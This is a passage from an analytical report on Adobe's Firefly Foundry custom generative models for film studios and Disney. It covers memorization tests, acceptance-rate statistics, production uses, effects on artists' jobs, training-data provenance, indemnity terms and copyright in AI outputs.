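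Majhi and Bagchi also warn about false alarms. An established copying test flagged 10 of 24 models that reproduced essentially nothing. Very typical outputs resemble many real pictures, including some the model never trained on. Majhi and Bagchi therefore compare the outputs with both the training pictures and a matching set held back from training. Software shuffles the labels "training" and "held back" many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the one observed. If none of 199 shuffles does, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

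A studio can only test the model on pictures it wasn't trained on if it sets some aside before training starts. It should hold back whole shots, because a single held-back frame would have nearly identical neighbours in the training data.

*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that copies of part of a picture are harder to find. For example, Brask may appear in a new pose in front of a sky copied from the first episode. Searching for matches to smaller sections of each picture would catch some of these copies.

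If the test finds copies, Adobe may not have to start again. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) trained a model on 2,500 pictures for 500 rounds to encourage copying. Suppressing the parts of the network most involved in the copying then made the outputs less like the training pictures, and it harmed prompt following less than other remedies did. Removing repeated frames before training again would still be the more obvious first step.

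The studio should also be careful about who receives the model's files. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) recovered about a fifth of the training pictures in most of their tests on small fine-tuned models.

### What an acceptance rate means

Suppose that artists review 100 outputs and accept 80. The model's true acceptance rate on similar prompts could easily be higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

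[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which gives a range of about 71 to 87 percent. If Adobe retunes the model and the next batch has an 85 percent acceptance rate, the improvement may be due to chance. Reviewing 400 outputs and accepting 320 would narrow the range to about 76 to 84 percent.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten outputs from each of ten prompts are not independent, because a prompt that the model handles badly will probably produce several bad outputs. One output from each of one hundred different prompts would give a more reliable result for the same amount of reviewing.

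The rule for acceptance can matter more than the sample size. In *MIBE*, GPT-Image-1.5 passed 28.1 percent of the time when both judges had to approve every point, and 61.2 percent of the time on the same images when each point needed only one judge's approval. A supplier and a customer using different rules could honestly report pass rates more than 30 points apart.

Accuracy on single characters also overstates accuracy on whole scenes. If a frame has four characters and each is independently right 95 percent of the time, all four are right 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). In a sequence of ten such shots, all ten are right only 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

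Real errors are not independent. When a generator in *MIBE* left out a person, that person's suit or tie sometimes appeared on someone else, so one error led to another. If errors always affected all four characters together, 95 percent of frames would be right, and about 60 percent of ten-shot sequences. Errors also persist between shots. A model that never learned the back of Brask's coat could fail in every shot of him walking away, however well it did on average. The 95 percent may also be too high if the studio measured it with one character in each picture.

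Artists improve the odds by choosing among several attempts. With three independent attempts at each shot, the chance of at least one correct frame rises from 81 to 99.4 percent, and the chance of getting all ten shots rises from 13 to 94 percent. Extra attempts help with random errors but not with the coat the model never learned. The chosen frames also have to match one another, which is a stricter requirement than each being right on its own.

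Software can make the first selection from the generated pictures. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) found that methods including picking the best of several attempts mainly improved character consistency, and some barely improved prompt following. If the software selects pictures by a similarity score, the studio should judge the result with a different measure, because the selection will raise that score even if artists see no improvement.

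The acceptance rate also depends on whether retouched outputs count. A wrong button may take a minute to fix in Photoshop, while a wrong face in a moving shot could take days. Reviewers should therefore sort outputs into usable as is, needing repair, and rejected, and record the repair time. If 60 of 100 pictures are ready and another 20 need 15 minutes of repair each, the acceptance rate is 80 percent, but an artist must work five hours to reach it.

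## Using the model in production

A Foundry model that is too unreliable for one job may still be useful for another. For example, a wrong button that would ruin a film close-up hardly matters on a planning board. In its January 2026 post for the film industry, Adobe suggested five jobs but described the hoped-for benefits more than the work itself.

### Five jobs for the model

Adobe says artists can use the models in Firefly Boards (a shared canvas for collecting and generating ideas) and Firefly Creative Production, as well as in Photoshop, Premiere and GenStudio. Fast Company Middle East adds Illustrator and After Effects. Adobe does not match these programs to the five jobs, so the pairings below are partly guesswork.

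| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Likely program | How finished it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short social videos | Prompts, approved art, existing clips | Clips for phones | Firefly app, Premiere, Creative Production | Ready to publish on a small screen |
| Parks and events | Prompts, art, the venue's layout | Pictures and animation for displays and apps | Firefly app, After Effects | Ready to publish, often at a large size |
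| Storyboards and early design | Rough sketches, prompts | Still pictures, rough scenes | Boards, Photoshop | Clear enough to discuss |
| Options on set | Camera footage, the shot list | Quick versions of a shot | Premiere, Boards | Clear enough to choose from |
| Post-production | Edited footage, with the fault marked | Corrected or missing shots | Premiere, After Effects | Indistinguishable from the shots around it |

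Social videos are probably the easiest of these to release, because they last only seconds and a phone screen hides small faults. Adobe's *Firefly Creative Production* describes how a team can then turn one approved video into versions with different aspect ratios, translated subtitles and new end cards, none of which needs a model trained on the characters. Keeping the story consistent is harder. Adobe suggests adding characters and story arcs, but if a 20-second clip gives Brask a brother, the writers of the next season have to account for him.

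Park displays get much closer scrutiny. Visitors may stand two metres from a wall-sized screen, and staff see the same loop hundreds of times a week. An error could also stay on screen for years.

"Fixing in Pre" plays on "fix it in post", the film crew's habit of leaving a problem for the editors. Computer Graphics World's *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX* offers some support for the idea from outside Adobe. It describes a compositor named Olmos, who combines filmed and computer-made elements into one shot and often works out what a client wants by process of elimination. Doing this with AI tools brings decisions forward and reduces big repairs later. The article also warns that clients can overestimate what AI can do in productions today.

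On set, speed matters more than polish. If a ten-hour shooting day costs $200,000, every minute costs about $330, so a crew cannot wait half an hour for a polished picture of the harbour behind the actors. Adobe also promises faster handling of dailies, the footage from each day's shooting. This work mostly involves copying, labelling and finding files. A model that recognises a studio's characters might help with the labelling, but its ability to generate new pictures would not.

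Post-production is the hardest job for a model like this, because a model that can make a convincing new clip cannot necessarily change one part of an existing clip and leave the rest alone. In *How to generate VFX in existing clip*, JustinNib (2025) asked on Adobe's forum how to add an effect to footage with Firefly. Someone replied that Firefly's image-to-video feature was for "creative motion generation, not precise VFX integration", and suggested After Effects for the compositing. That exchange was about the general Firefly model in August 2025, and a newer or retrained model may do better.

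The generated files also need enough colour depth for film work. A common image file stores 256 levels of brightness for each colour. Suppose a generated night sky uses only 20 of them, and the colourist doubles its brightness to match the previous shot. The sky still has 20 levels, now twice as far apart, and the audience may see bands. Film effects teams avoid this by using files with far more levels. Adobe does not appear to have published the resolution or colour depth of Foundry's output, so a studio should ask before planning effects work around the model.

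Many effects companies also composite in Nuke, a program made by Foundry, a company unrelated to Adobe. They could connect a Firefly Foundry model to Nuke through Adobe's programming interface, but their artists would not get the ready-made integration that Adobe advertises for its own programs.

### Why concept art can be wrong

People use concept art to decide what to make, and then other people make it. Suppose an artist generates 40 pictures of a theme park version of Brask's harbour and shows colleagues the best three. The 37 rejects took a few minutes. If the lighthouse in one of the three has no door, the architect will add one.

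Nobody redraws a final frame, so a mistake the last reviewer misses ends up in the film. The frame also has to match decisions the director has already made, such as where the actor stands and which side the light comes from. An unexpected boat in concept art might give the designers an idea, but someone has to remove it from a finished shot.

A catalogue of finished films teaches a model what good shots look like, but it contains few examples of a faulty shot next to its repair. InterPositive, an AI company that has joined Netflix, instead filmed a dataset on a soundstage. Its founder says in a statement on Netflix's website that the aim was to capture what happens on a set, with the consistency and controls that filmmakers expect. A studio that wants to use Foundry for repairs might get more from its effects department's old working files, which show shots before and after the work, than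 from another hundred finished films.

In concept art, a finished-looking picture can hide how little anyone has decided. A rough sketch is obviously unfinished, but when a model turns it into a full painting, it fills in materials, lighting and distances that the designer never considered. An executive may then approve something that can't be built, such as an impossible staircase.

### Disney's theme parks

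Walt Disney Imagineering, the customer with the most public evidence of use, mostly works at the forgiving end of this range. Its designers normally go from a hand-drawn sketch to polished concept art, then to detailed 3D renderings and finally to CAD models, which are precise enough for construction. In June 2026, Adobe described three Foundry tools for this process:

- A sketch-to-image model turns a rough drawing into finished 2D concept art, so a designer can try dozens of versions.
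- A custom image model generates pictures from five franchises: Mickey & Friends, Frozen, Moana, Lilo & Stitch and Cars.
- A 3D capability turns 2D art into prototypes, which designers can use to plan a build, estimate materials and talk to engineers.

All five franchises began as animation, which spares Disney most of the trouble with actors' faces.

The 3D capability is the most ambitious of the three because a painting does not show an object's back or its exact size, so the software has to guess both. If it makes a rock formation 10 percent too large in every direction, the estimate for paint, which depends on surface area, will be 21 percent too high (1.1²), and the estimate for concrete, which depends on volume, will be 33 percent too high (1.1³). Such errors are tolerable in a first discussion with engineers, but somebody has to set the real dimensions before anyone orders concrete.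 Adobe also promises faster work through to "construction-quality CAD models", but has not shown how a generated prototype becomes one.

Theme Park Insider's *Here is how Disney is using AI in theme park design* (2026) gives a firsthand account of Imagineers using Foundry at their headquarters in Glendale, California, several weeks before the June announcement. The Imagineers began by calling for an assistant named Jarvis, after the one in the Iron Man films. The system turned sketches into concept art and then into 3D models, and could draw on Imagineering's digital library of characters and environments. This suggests that Disney has combined the image models with a search tool and some kind of assistant, though the article does not specify which parts Adobe built.

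The visit makes Adobe's wording in June look odd. Descriptions of Imagineering's use have moved back and forth for a year:

| Date | Source | Description |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | VentureBeat | An early customer |
| January 2026 | Adobe, film industry post | "Already working with" Foundry |
| Spring 2026 | Theme Park Insider | Imagineers seen using it |
| 16 June 2026 | Adobe, press release | Imagineers "will soon" use the models |
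| 9 November 2026 | Adobe, press release | "Already using" Foundry |
| 9 November 2026 | Adobe, blog post | "Experimenting with" Foundry |

These can all be true if a small research team had working tools by the spring and most designers did not. That fits the June and November releases, which both name Imagineering's research and development arm as the user. "Experimenting" is probably the safest description for now. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) and *Adobe Disney AI alliance and Google partnership* (Stout) both reported that Imagineering was already using the service, but they closely follow Adobe's release and add no independent evidence.

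### Disney after Sora

Disney allied with Adobe after a deal with OpenAI failed. Disney and OpenAI had announced a $1 billion agreement that would have let the public make videos of Disney characters with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026), the deal collapsed when OpenAI decided to scrap Sora. Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* reports that the shutdown came three months into the deal.

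Foundry is for the studio's own staff, whereas Disney's Sora deal with OpenAI was for fans, so Adobe has not simply taken OpenAI's place. Creative Bloq considers the nearest replacement for the Sora deal to be an agreement that lets TikTok creators use Disney's properties.

The more useful lesson from Sora is that depending on a supplier is risky. *Critterz*, a feature-length cartoon meant to show off OpenAI's video technology, missed its planned debut at the Cannes Film Festival after Sora's shutdown. Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported in May that the producers were looking for a new AI partner and hoped to release the film in early 2027. A studio that builds its production around a model on Adobe's servers takes a similar risk, although Adobe is less likely to abandon tools for artists, since they are its main business.

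The November alliance extends the work to two more parts of Disney. StudioLAB will start with post-production and visual effects, which leave the least room for error. Its purpose is to prototype ideas and turn experiments into proven tools, so its first projects may never reach a film. Sonia Doshi, a vice president there, talked about expanding "the toolbox for our storytellers" but did not name a production.

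Disney's other new partner in the alliance, ESPN Edge, develops technology for the sports broadcaster ESPN. It will look for uses of AI in highlights, documentaries and the ESPN archive. Adobe has not announced a Foundry model for it. Generating new footage would be a strange choice for sport, because viewers want to see what actually happened in the game. Searching the archive and cutting highlights seem more promising, and neither requires a model that generates images or video.

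Part of the alliance is also marketing. Adobe can promote its work with Disney's resorts, cruise line, ESPN Edge and StudioLAB, and will "increase its presence across Disney's media platforms". The Disney executive quoted in the release runs corporate alliances rather than a film or design team, and Adobe's title, "an Official AI Innovation Partner", sounds a lot like a sponsorship title. The companies have not published the financial terms, so it is unclear which pays the other more. The alliance is therefore weaker evidence that Disney is satisfied with Foundry than an ordinary purchase would be.

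Disney is relying on more than Foundry to shape what its artists use. The day after the alliance, Adobe announced a wider partnership with Google, whose image and video models already run in Adobe's programs. Stout reports that the two companies will also explore a customised Google image model for Photoshop. According to Axios, Disney had earlier sent Google a cease-and-desist letter over alleged AI-related copyright infringement. Disney's artists may therefore find their company's model in the same software as Google's.

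### What other customers have shown

No released film, series or advertising campaign appears to credit a Foundry model so far, but studios may have used one without saying so. *The Brutalist* won three Academy Awards but also became known for a controversy over its use of AI (Hannan, 2026, *AI & the Film Industry*). After that reaction, a studio might prefer not to mention even a small use of Foundry, such as repairing a few shots.

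Home Depot has revealed little since the launch. Its marketing chief, Molly Battin, called Foundry "an exciting step forward" in October 2025. In 2026 Stacie Santana, its director of marketing operations, joined Elsakr in an Adobe webinar. The slides, Adobe's *Imagination to Impact* (2026), contain no results from Home Depot, though Santana may have given some in the conversation. They describe Foundry's training as "deep tuning of all model parameters", which settles a technical point that Elsakr's interviews had left open.

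The AI film studio Promise has at least shown a film, *My friend, Zeph*, a short that its co-founder Dave Clark directed for Adobe's Generative AI Film Festival in October 2025. Adobe's *Behind the shorts at the Generative AI Film Festival at MAX 2025* (2025) credits Firefly (including Google's Veo 3.1 and Luma AI's Ray 3), Boards and Substance Painter, all of which other Adobe customers can use. Promise also has its own production software, Muse, and TheWrap's *Promise AI Studio Adds Google, Michael Ovitz as Investors* reported that a partnership with Google had helped develop it. Foundry is probably one of several options at Promise.

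Two more shorts premiered at Adobe's venue during the Sundance festival, about a week after Adobe presented Foundry to the film industry. Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026) describes the filmmakers using Firefly's ordinary image, video and audio generators rather than a Foundry model, then finishing the work in Photoshop, Premiere, After Effects and Audition. The films are evidence that artists can make a short with Adobe's general tools, which if anything weakens the case for a small production to order its own model.

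The other January partners have shown even less. B5 Studios had several active projects when it launched, according to TheWrap's *Former Disney Production President Sean Bailey Launches B5 Studios*, but none has a public link to Foundry. Cantina Creative's best-known work for Adobe predates Foundry. Its *Adobe : Sevoi* describes a 2023 commission for marketing and demonstration material about 3D tools in After Effects, and the studio may have a similar role with Foundry. The directors David Ayer and Jaume Collet-Serra do not appear to have discussed any work with the models since January.

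A year after the launch, the only deployment that anyone outside the two companies has described seeing is at Imagineering, where the output is mostly concept art.

### Turning months into days

Kyle Laughlin, who runs technology research at Imagineering, told Axios that Foundry removes much of the "back and forth" and turns months of work into days. Creative Bloq later wrote of "days or even hours" in describing the idea behind the alliance. Neither article names a project or gives a starting or finishing time, and Disney has not published measurements of the time saved.

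The claim could still be accurate for some tasks. Suppose an illustrator needs three days to paint a designer's sketch but is busy with other projects, so the painting comes back after two weeks. Four rounds take eight weeks. If the designer can generate a good enough picture the same day, four rounds take four days. The work then takes less than a week instead of two months, although the model has replaced only 12 days of painting, because the rest of the time was spent waiting for the illustrator.

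Savings like this shorten the whole project by a much smaller proportion, because construction, safety testing and budget disputes take as long as before. Adobe acknowledges that an attraction can take years to get from concept to finished experience. If a five-year project includes six months of concept drawing and the models cut that to six days, the project gets shorter by just under 10 percent, assuming no other work was happening during those six months.

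Adobe reports a smaller reduction for its own marketing than the cut from eight weeks to four days, which is 90 percent. It says generative AI cut the production of its Black Friday campaign from weeks to days and reduced time to market by 60 percent. Both can be true, since a 60 percent cut turns 15 working days into six. The Black Friday figure does not show how much of the reduction, if any, was due to Foundry.

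Waiting for approvals may account for much of the time a production takes. Adobe claims that Frame.io, its software for sharing and reviewing work, can make delivery 3.6 times faster without generating any images. Even if that figure is exaggerated, a studio whose delays come mostly from slow approvals should try to fix those before paying for a custom model.

The webinar slides make the boldest claims. One slide, headed "Adobe has solved this", lists five figures for speed, return on investment and compliance with brand rules, including "10x" and "93%". The slide names no customer or method, and it comes before the slides that introduce Foundry, so the figures may describe Adobe's other products.

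A studio could get a much better figure from a small trial. It would give matched assignments to two teams, one with the model and one without, and count every hour until approval, including time spent on rejected pictures and retouching. It should also count the hours spent preparing the training data, which are easy to forget once the model is working.

### What happens to artists' jobs

The example of the designer and the illustrator also shows why concept artists are worried, since the designer gets pictures sooner by not having to ask the illustrator. Effects artists have a similar concern about their work correcting shots and painting out mistakes, because Adobe lists correcting scenes and polishing final frames among Foundry's uses. Before Foundry existed, members of the animators' union's negotiating committee opposed the 2024 contract partly because of its weak terms on AI.

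Adobe replies that studios want AI that "elevates creators — not replaces them". On its website, Adobe calls AI "a tool for, not a replacement of, human creativity". Laughlin, for Disney, says the tools let Imagineers explore bigger ideas and spend more time on creative details. This is probably true for the designers who keep their jobs, but other people may lose work because of the same tools.

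Adobe speaks differently to marketing departments. In its webinar slides, it urges companies to "move scaled production toward full automation" and places "true ROI" at the fully automated end of the scale. It also notes that marketing budgets are "flat to declining". If a company makes five times as many pictures with the same budget, it has 80 percent less to spend on each. These slides concern advertising more than film, but Adobe sells Foundry to both industries.

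The most hopeful argument for artists is that cheaper work leads to more of it. Adobe and Disney both expect faster tools to allow more creative projects. For example, if rendering took 40 percent of a concept artist's time and the model removed nine-tenths of it, each project would need 64 percent of the former hours. The studio would then need about 56 percent more projects to employ the same number of artists. Disney could easily explore that many more ideas on paper, but it is much less likely to build 56 percent more rides. The number of films is similarly limited by how much time audiences have to watch them.

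Outside forecasters agree more on the direction of AI's effect on film than on its size. Hannan expects AI to disrupt film more than many other industries, and notes that automation may remove some jobs while creating more specialised ones. For *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, McKinsey interviewed more than 20 media leaders and found that some were rethinking their strategies while worrying about the effect on labour. B5's Bailey told McKinsey that AI might be a bigger platform shift than any the industry had seen. These expectations come mostly from people who make or study business decisions, and they don't include figures for jobs lost or gained.

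Jobs lost to AI will be difficult to count. Strikes, cuts at streaming services and productions moving abroad were already reducing work in Hollywood after 2022, so a fall in total employment does not show AI's effect. Disney could provide better evidence by reporting how many concept artists it hired, and how many hours they worked per project, before and after Foundry. Neither Disney nor Adobe appears to have published such figures.

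Junior artists may be the most at risk of losing work, because they often learn by cleaning up shots and finishing other people's drawings, the tasks a studio would most like to give to a model. But studios need experienced artists to catch a Foundry model's mistakes, such as making Brask's muzzle slightly too short. If studios stop hiring beginners, they may have trouble finding experienced artists in ten years.

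## Legal risk and ownership of the results

Adobe calls Foundry models "commercially safe" and "IP-protected". Its introduction to the service describes Firefly's outputs as "100% commercially safe" because Adobe had the right to use the training data. The right to use that data is only one of four legal issues for a studio. The others are whether a particular picture infringes someone's rights, who pays if that person sues, and whether the studio can stop others from copying the picture.

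A lawfully trained model can still generate an infringing picture, and even a picture that doesn't infringe anyone's rights may not be protected by copyright.

### Where Firefly's training data came from

Adobe trained its first commercial Firefly model mostly on images from Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators license their pictures. It tells contributors that the rest of the data was openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Its page *Commercially safe creative AI* also says that Adobe does not train Firefly on customers' content or on material mined from the web.

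In April 2024 Bloomberg found that the stock images used to train Firefly included pictures made by other companies' AI. According to its article, reprinted as The Star's *Adobe's 'ethical' Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), about 5 percent of the training images were AI-generated. Some came from Midjourney, an image generator whose makers had scraped pictures from across the internet. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, which required them to label the images as AI-generated but not to name the tool.

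An Adobe employee told contributors in June 2023 that the commercial model would not be trained on AI-generated images, but by September Adobe had included them. Adobe explained this in online discussion groups, while its public marketing continued to contrast Firefly with models trained on scraped data.

Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to Adobe Stock to keep out trademarks, logos, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. Moderators should catch Mickey Mouse, but they are much less likely to recognise a little-known illustrator's character reproduced by Midjourney.

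Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that the AI-generated images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, although they undermined Adobe's claim to be different from its competitors. That seems right, because images made entirely by AI generally have no copyright in the United States. Training on such an image does not copy a protected work unless the image itself reproduces one.

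Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 for allegedly copying their characters. Disney's later alliance with Adobe is awkward because Adobe had trained a model partly on Midjourney's images. Adobe does not seem to have stopped using AI-generated material. In September 2026 it paid a bonus to contributors whose work it had considered for training, and it lists generative AI content among the eligible types.

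Some photographers and illustrators also object to Adobe's use of their work. In VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly*, several said that Adobe had trained Firefly on their images without express notice or consent. Adobe (2023) answered that its contributor agreement already covered training, and announced the first bonus. Eric Urquhart, who joined Adobe Stock in 2012, accepted that Adobe had acted within its rights but considered its conduct unethical, according to DIYPhotography's *Surprise! Adobe Stock creators aren’t thrilled with Adobe’s “ethically sourced” generative AI*. A contributor who posted *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* on Adobe's forum complained that contributors still could not refuse.

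Animators whose old drawings may train a Foundry model could make much the same complaints.

### Lawsuits and fair use

The best-known lawsuit over Adobe's training data concerns SlimLM, a family of small language models that Adobe designed to help people with documents on their phones, not Firefly. The author Elizabeth Lyon filed the proposed class action in December 2025, alleging that SlimLM's training data included pirated books. If that is true, it reflects badly on how carefully Adobe checked a dataset that others compiled, but it does not show that Adobe trained Firefly unlawfully. No court appears to have ruled on Firefly's training.

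Most American cases about AI training depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence from Anthropic and Meta, which had trained language models on books. The judge in the Meta case warned that such training would often be illegal, and the judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated copies. Courts rejected the same defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool.

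These rulings have little bearing on licensed training, because a company with a valid licence doesn't need fair use. Adobe might still need fair use as a defence if a contributor uploaded someone else's photograph, because the contributor had no right to license it. But if courts broadly accept fair use, models trained on scraped pictures will become less risky, and a studio will have less reason to pay extra for Firefly's licensed training.

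### When an output infringes

To win a copyright case, the owner of an older work usually has to show that the maker of the new one had access to it and that the two are substantially similar in their protected parts. Accidental copying is still infringement. Licensed training data makes it less likely, but an artist could still describe a rival's character so precisely that the model reproduces it.

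Foundry may add to this risk, because its models learn from whatever is in the studio's catalogue, including anything the studio failed to clear. Adobe's Foundry product page describes training on a company's own intellectual property as "making it commercially safe", but this is only true if the studio cleared the rights correctly.

Suppose the fox series used a freelancer's painting of a lighthouse, and nobody can find the contract. If the freelancer still owns the copyright, every generated picture that closely copies the painting could infringe it, even though the studio has shown the original on television for years. A new lighthouse in a similar style would be much safer, because copyright does not protect style.

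Besides the copyright risk, a generated logo might infringe a trademark, and a generated character with a film star's face might violate the star's right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of a person's likeness.

### Who pays if someone sues

Adobe offers some customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against certain legal claims and pay the resulting damages. In an undated leaflet, Adobe promises enterprise customers an option covering "all outputs generated by Firefly", but the contracts are much narrower.

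Adobe does not appear to have published its contract terms for Foundry. Adobe's *Product terms* page links to terms for Custom Models and Firefly Services, which are the closest public guide:

| Product | Claims covered | Customer's own material | Edited output | Most Adobe will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Cloud plans with Firefly indemnity | Copyright, trademark, publicity, privacy | Excluded if the material alone would have caused the claim | Excluded if the claim arises from the edit | $10,000 per output or claim |
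| Firefly programming interface, if the order includes indemnity | The same, plus patents | Same exclusion | Same exclusion | Depends on the main contract |
| Firefly Custom Models | Whatever the Creative Cloud licence covers | Training data counts as the customer's input | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |
| Eligible Google and OpenAI models | Copyright, patents, moral rights, trade secrets | Excluded | Only unmodified output is covered | Depends on the main contract |
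| Foundry | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The treatment of customers' material matters most for Foundry. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026), the product specific licensing terms for Custom Models, classifies the customer's training pictures as input. Adobe does not cover a claim if a non-text input would have caused the same claim on its own. If Foundry follows this rule, Adobe would not cover the freelancer's claim over the lighthouse, because the studio supplied the painting. It would still cover a claim over a generated harbour that turned out to copy a photograph from Adobe Stock.

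This division of risk is fair, since Adobe cannot know whether the studio has lost an old contract. But it means the indemnity mostly protects the studio from mistakes in Adobe's data, while a studio buying Foundry is probably more worried about mistakes in its own data.

Coverage is harder to judge once an output has been edited. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) for its programming interfaces excludes claims to the extent that they arise from modifying an output, "including with any Adobe Products and Services", or from combining it with other material. That includes edits made in Photoshop, even though Adobe sells Foundry partly on how well it works with Photoshop. The most natural reading is that Adobe still covers a fault that was there before the edit. On that reading, Adobe would cover a claim that a generated harbour copied someone's photograph, even if an artist later brightened the image, but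 not a claim over a rival's ship that the artist painted into it.

Adobe might argue for a broader exclusion, so a studio should keep an unedited copy of every generated file it uses, along with the prompt. Adobe covers outputs only after they are downloaded or exported in another way listed in the terms, so the studio should also export each file by one of those methods. There is a newer version of these terms, and the studio needs to check the version named in its order.

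Even a covered claim can cost far more than Adobe will pay. For eligible Creative Cloud plans, Adobe (2026) limits its total liability to $10,000 per output or per set of related claims. A US court can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Large customers usually sign different contracts. Adobe's *General Terms (2024v1)* (2024), which Adobe has since replaced, limited indemnity payments to $3 million or twice the customer's fees under the order, whichever was greater. A studio paying $5 million would have had up to $10 million of cover. It could not have claimed its own lost profits, which might be the largest loss if a film were pulled from cinemas. Adobe also had the sole right to control the defence and settle, which a studio might dislike in a dispute over its main character.

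The studio also needs to check whether the indemnity covers every type of output it plans to use. Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025) lists text-to-image, vector graphics, video and sound effects, but omits Foundry, Custom Models and 3D models, and excludes anything in beta. Adobe can add features to this list, and may promise more in a private Foundry contract. The contract should name the Foundry model and each type of output, and specify whether an edited frame in a finished film still counts as Adobe's output.

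### Other companies' models inside Firefly

The legal position changes when an artist switches from Firefly to another company's model in the same app. Under its general rules, Adobe treats these models as third-party services and can stop offering them at any time. Its claims about licensed training data apply only to its own models.

Since May 2026 some customers have had a limited indemnity for other companies' models too. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026) restricts it to finished image and video models from Google and OpenAI, and to customers on certain paid licences. The indemnity does not cover models from Runway, Kling or ByteDance.

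The protection is also weaker than Firefly's. Adobe's *Partner models in Firefly Creative Production for Enterprise* says that it excludes trademark, publicity and privacy claims, and may not apply if the customer should have known that an output infringed. The trademark exclusion matters for film characters because many famous ones are also trademarks. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) for these models also excludes claims arising from the customer's input or fine-tuning data.

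For example, an artist might generate a still of Brask with the Foundry model and then use Google's Veo to make him walk. The clip depends on two companies' training data, and the still counts as the customer's input to Veo. If the still contains the freelancer's lighthouse, neither company's indemnity is likely to help. A producer watching the finished clip could easily miss that a second model was used.

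In Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model*, Ian Dean argued that Adobe should make the difference clearer when users generate something, because they may assume that the Adobe name covers everything in the app. A studio can reduce the risk by limiting staff to approved models, which administrators can do in at least Firefly Creative Production. Adobe promises that other companies will not train on what customers send to their models through that service.

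### Who controls the data, the outputs and the model

Adobe says customers keep "full ownership of both training data and model outputs". Elsakr made a similar promise about outputs to VentureBeat and said customers' material stays out of the base model. Neither statement covers the retrained parameters, which hold everything the model has learned about Brask.

Adobe's enterprise terms on generative AI (Adobe, 2025) mostly support the promise about training. The terms bar Adobe from training generative models on a customer's data without written consent, unless the training is for that customer's sole benefit. Adobe may still analyse inputs and outputs to improve its AI features. For example, it could learn from a studio's work that its models draw tails badly and fix the problem for everyone without training on the studio's pictures. Adobe has since replaced these terms as well.

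Adobe probably keeps the model's parameters. Under its 2024 general terms, Adobe kept all rights in anything its staff developed for a customer during consulting work, and the customer only had a licence to use it during the contract. A Foundry model might count as such work, although a private contract could set different terms. Adobe says it cannot give customers a copy of their Custom Models because the models only run with its own technology.

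In practice, whoever runs the servers controls the model. Even if a contract gave the studio the model's parameters, the studio might not be able to use them. Deep tuning changes all of the parameters, so what the model learned about Brask is mixed in with Adobe's general model, and Adobe would have to hand over much of Firefly with it. It is also unclear whether parameters can be copyrighted, because they are set by a training program and not by a person.

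A studio could face several problems later:

- **The contract ends.** Under the 2024 terms, the customer's licence stopped immediately, and it had 30 days to retrieve its data. A studio halfway through a film would need a longer transition, and should also require Adobe to delete the model.
- **The base model is retired.** Custom Models customers have to retrain when Adobe stops supporting the Firefly model underneath. A Foundry contract should specify how much notice Adobe gives and who pays for the retraining.
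- **The studio sells the franchise.** Customers could transfer the 2024 contract to a new owner of the whole company, but otherwise needed Adobe's consent. Someone who bought only the fox series might not get its model.
- **Adobe's engineers move on to other clients.** The 2024 terms let Adobe use confidential information that its staff happened to remember. A studio showing them an unreleased design would want to remove that clause.

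In its terms for Creative Cloud and its APIs, Adobe forbids customers from using Firefly's outputs to train or improve any other AI system. If the same rule applies to Foundry, a studio that used it for shots throughout a series might not be allowed to give the finished episodes to Runway for training, even though it owns them. Over several years, more and more of its catalogue could become unavailable to Adobe's competitors for training. The studio should negotiate this restriction before it generates any shots, or at least record which frames contain generated material.

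### Copyright in a generated picture

Adobe agrees in its enterprise terms that the customer owns the output "as between the parties", which means Adobe won't claim ownership of it. The studio can stop others from copying the output only if it has copyright protection, which a contract cannot create. Adobe warns in the same terms that outputs may not be protectable.

American copyright requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

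The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that prompts alone do not earn a user copyright in the output, however many the user writes. Prompts do not give users enough control over how current systems turn their ideas into a picture. The office had already refused to register a picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts, after Allen declined to exclude the generated parts from the claim. Allen challenged the refusal in federal court in 2024. The office does accept copyright in the parts that a person made, including a drawing that remains visible in the output and creative changes made afterwards, and it judges each work separately.

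Suppose an artist asks the Foundry model for Brask on deck at night, and the studio prints the unedited result on a poster. Under the office's approach, the new pose, lighting and composition have no copyright. But Brask is still protected by the copyright in the original drawings and episodes, so a stranger who sold copies of the poster would infringe the studio's rights in the character. This protection is an advantage of working with an established franchise.

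The advantage disappears when the model generates a new character. If the artist prompts for a one-eyed otter as a new villain and uses the first result, a competitor might legally be able to copy the otter. If a staff artist redrew it later, copyright would protect only what the artist added. A studio should therefore have people design its new characters.

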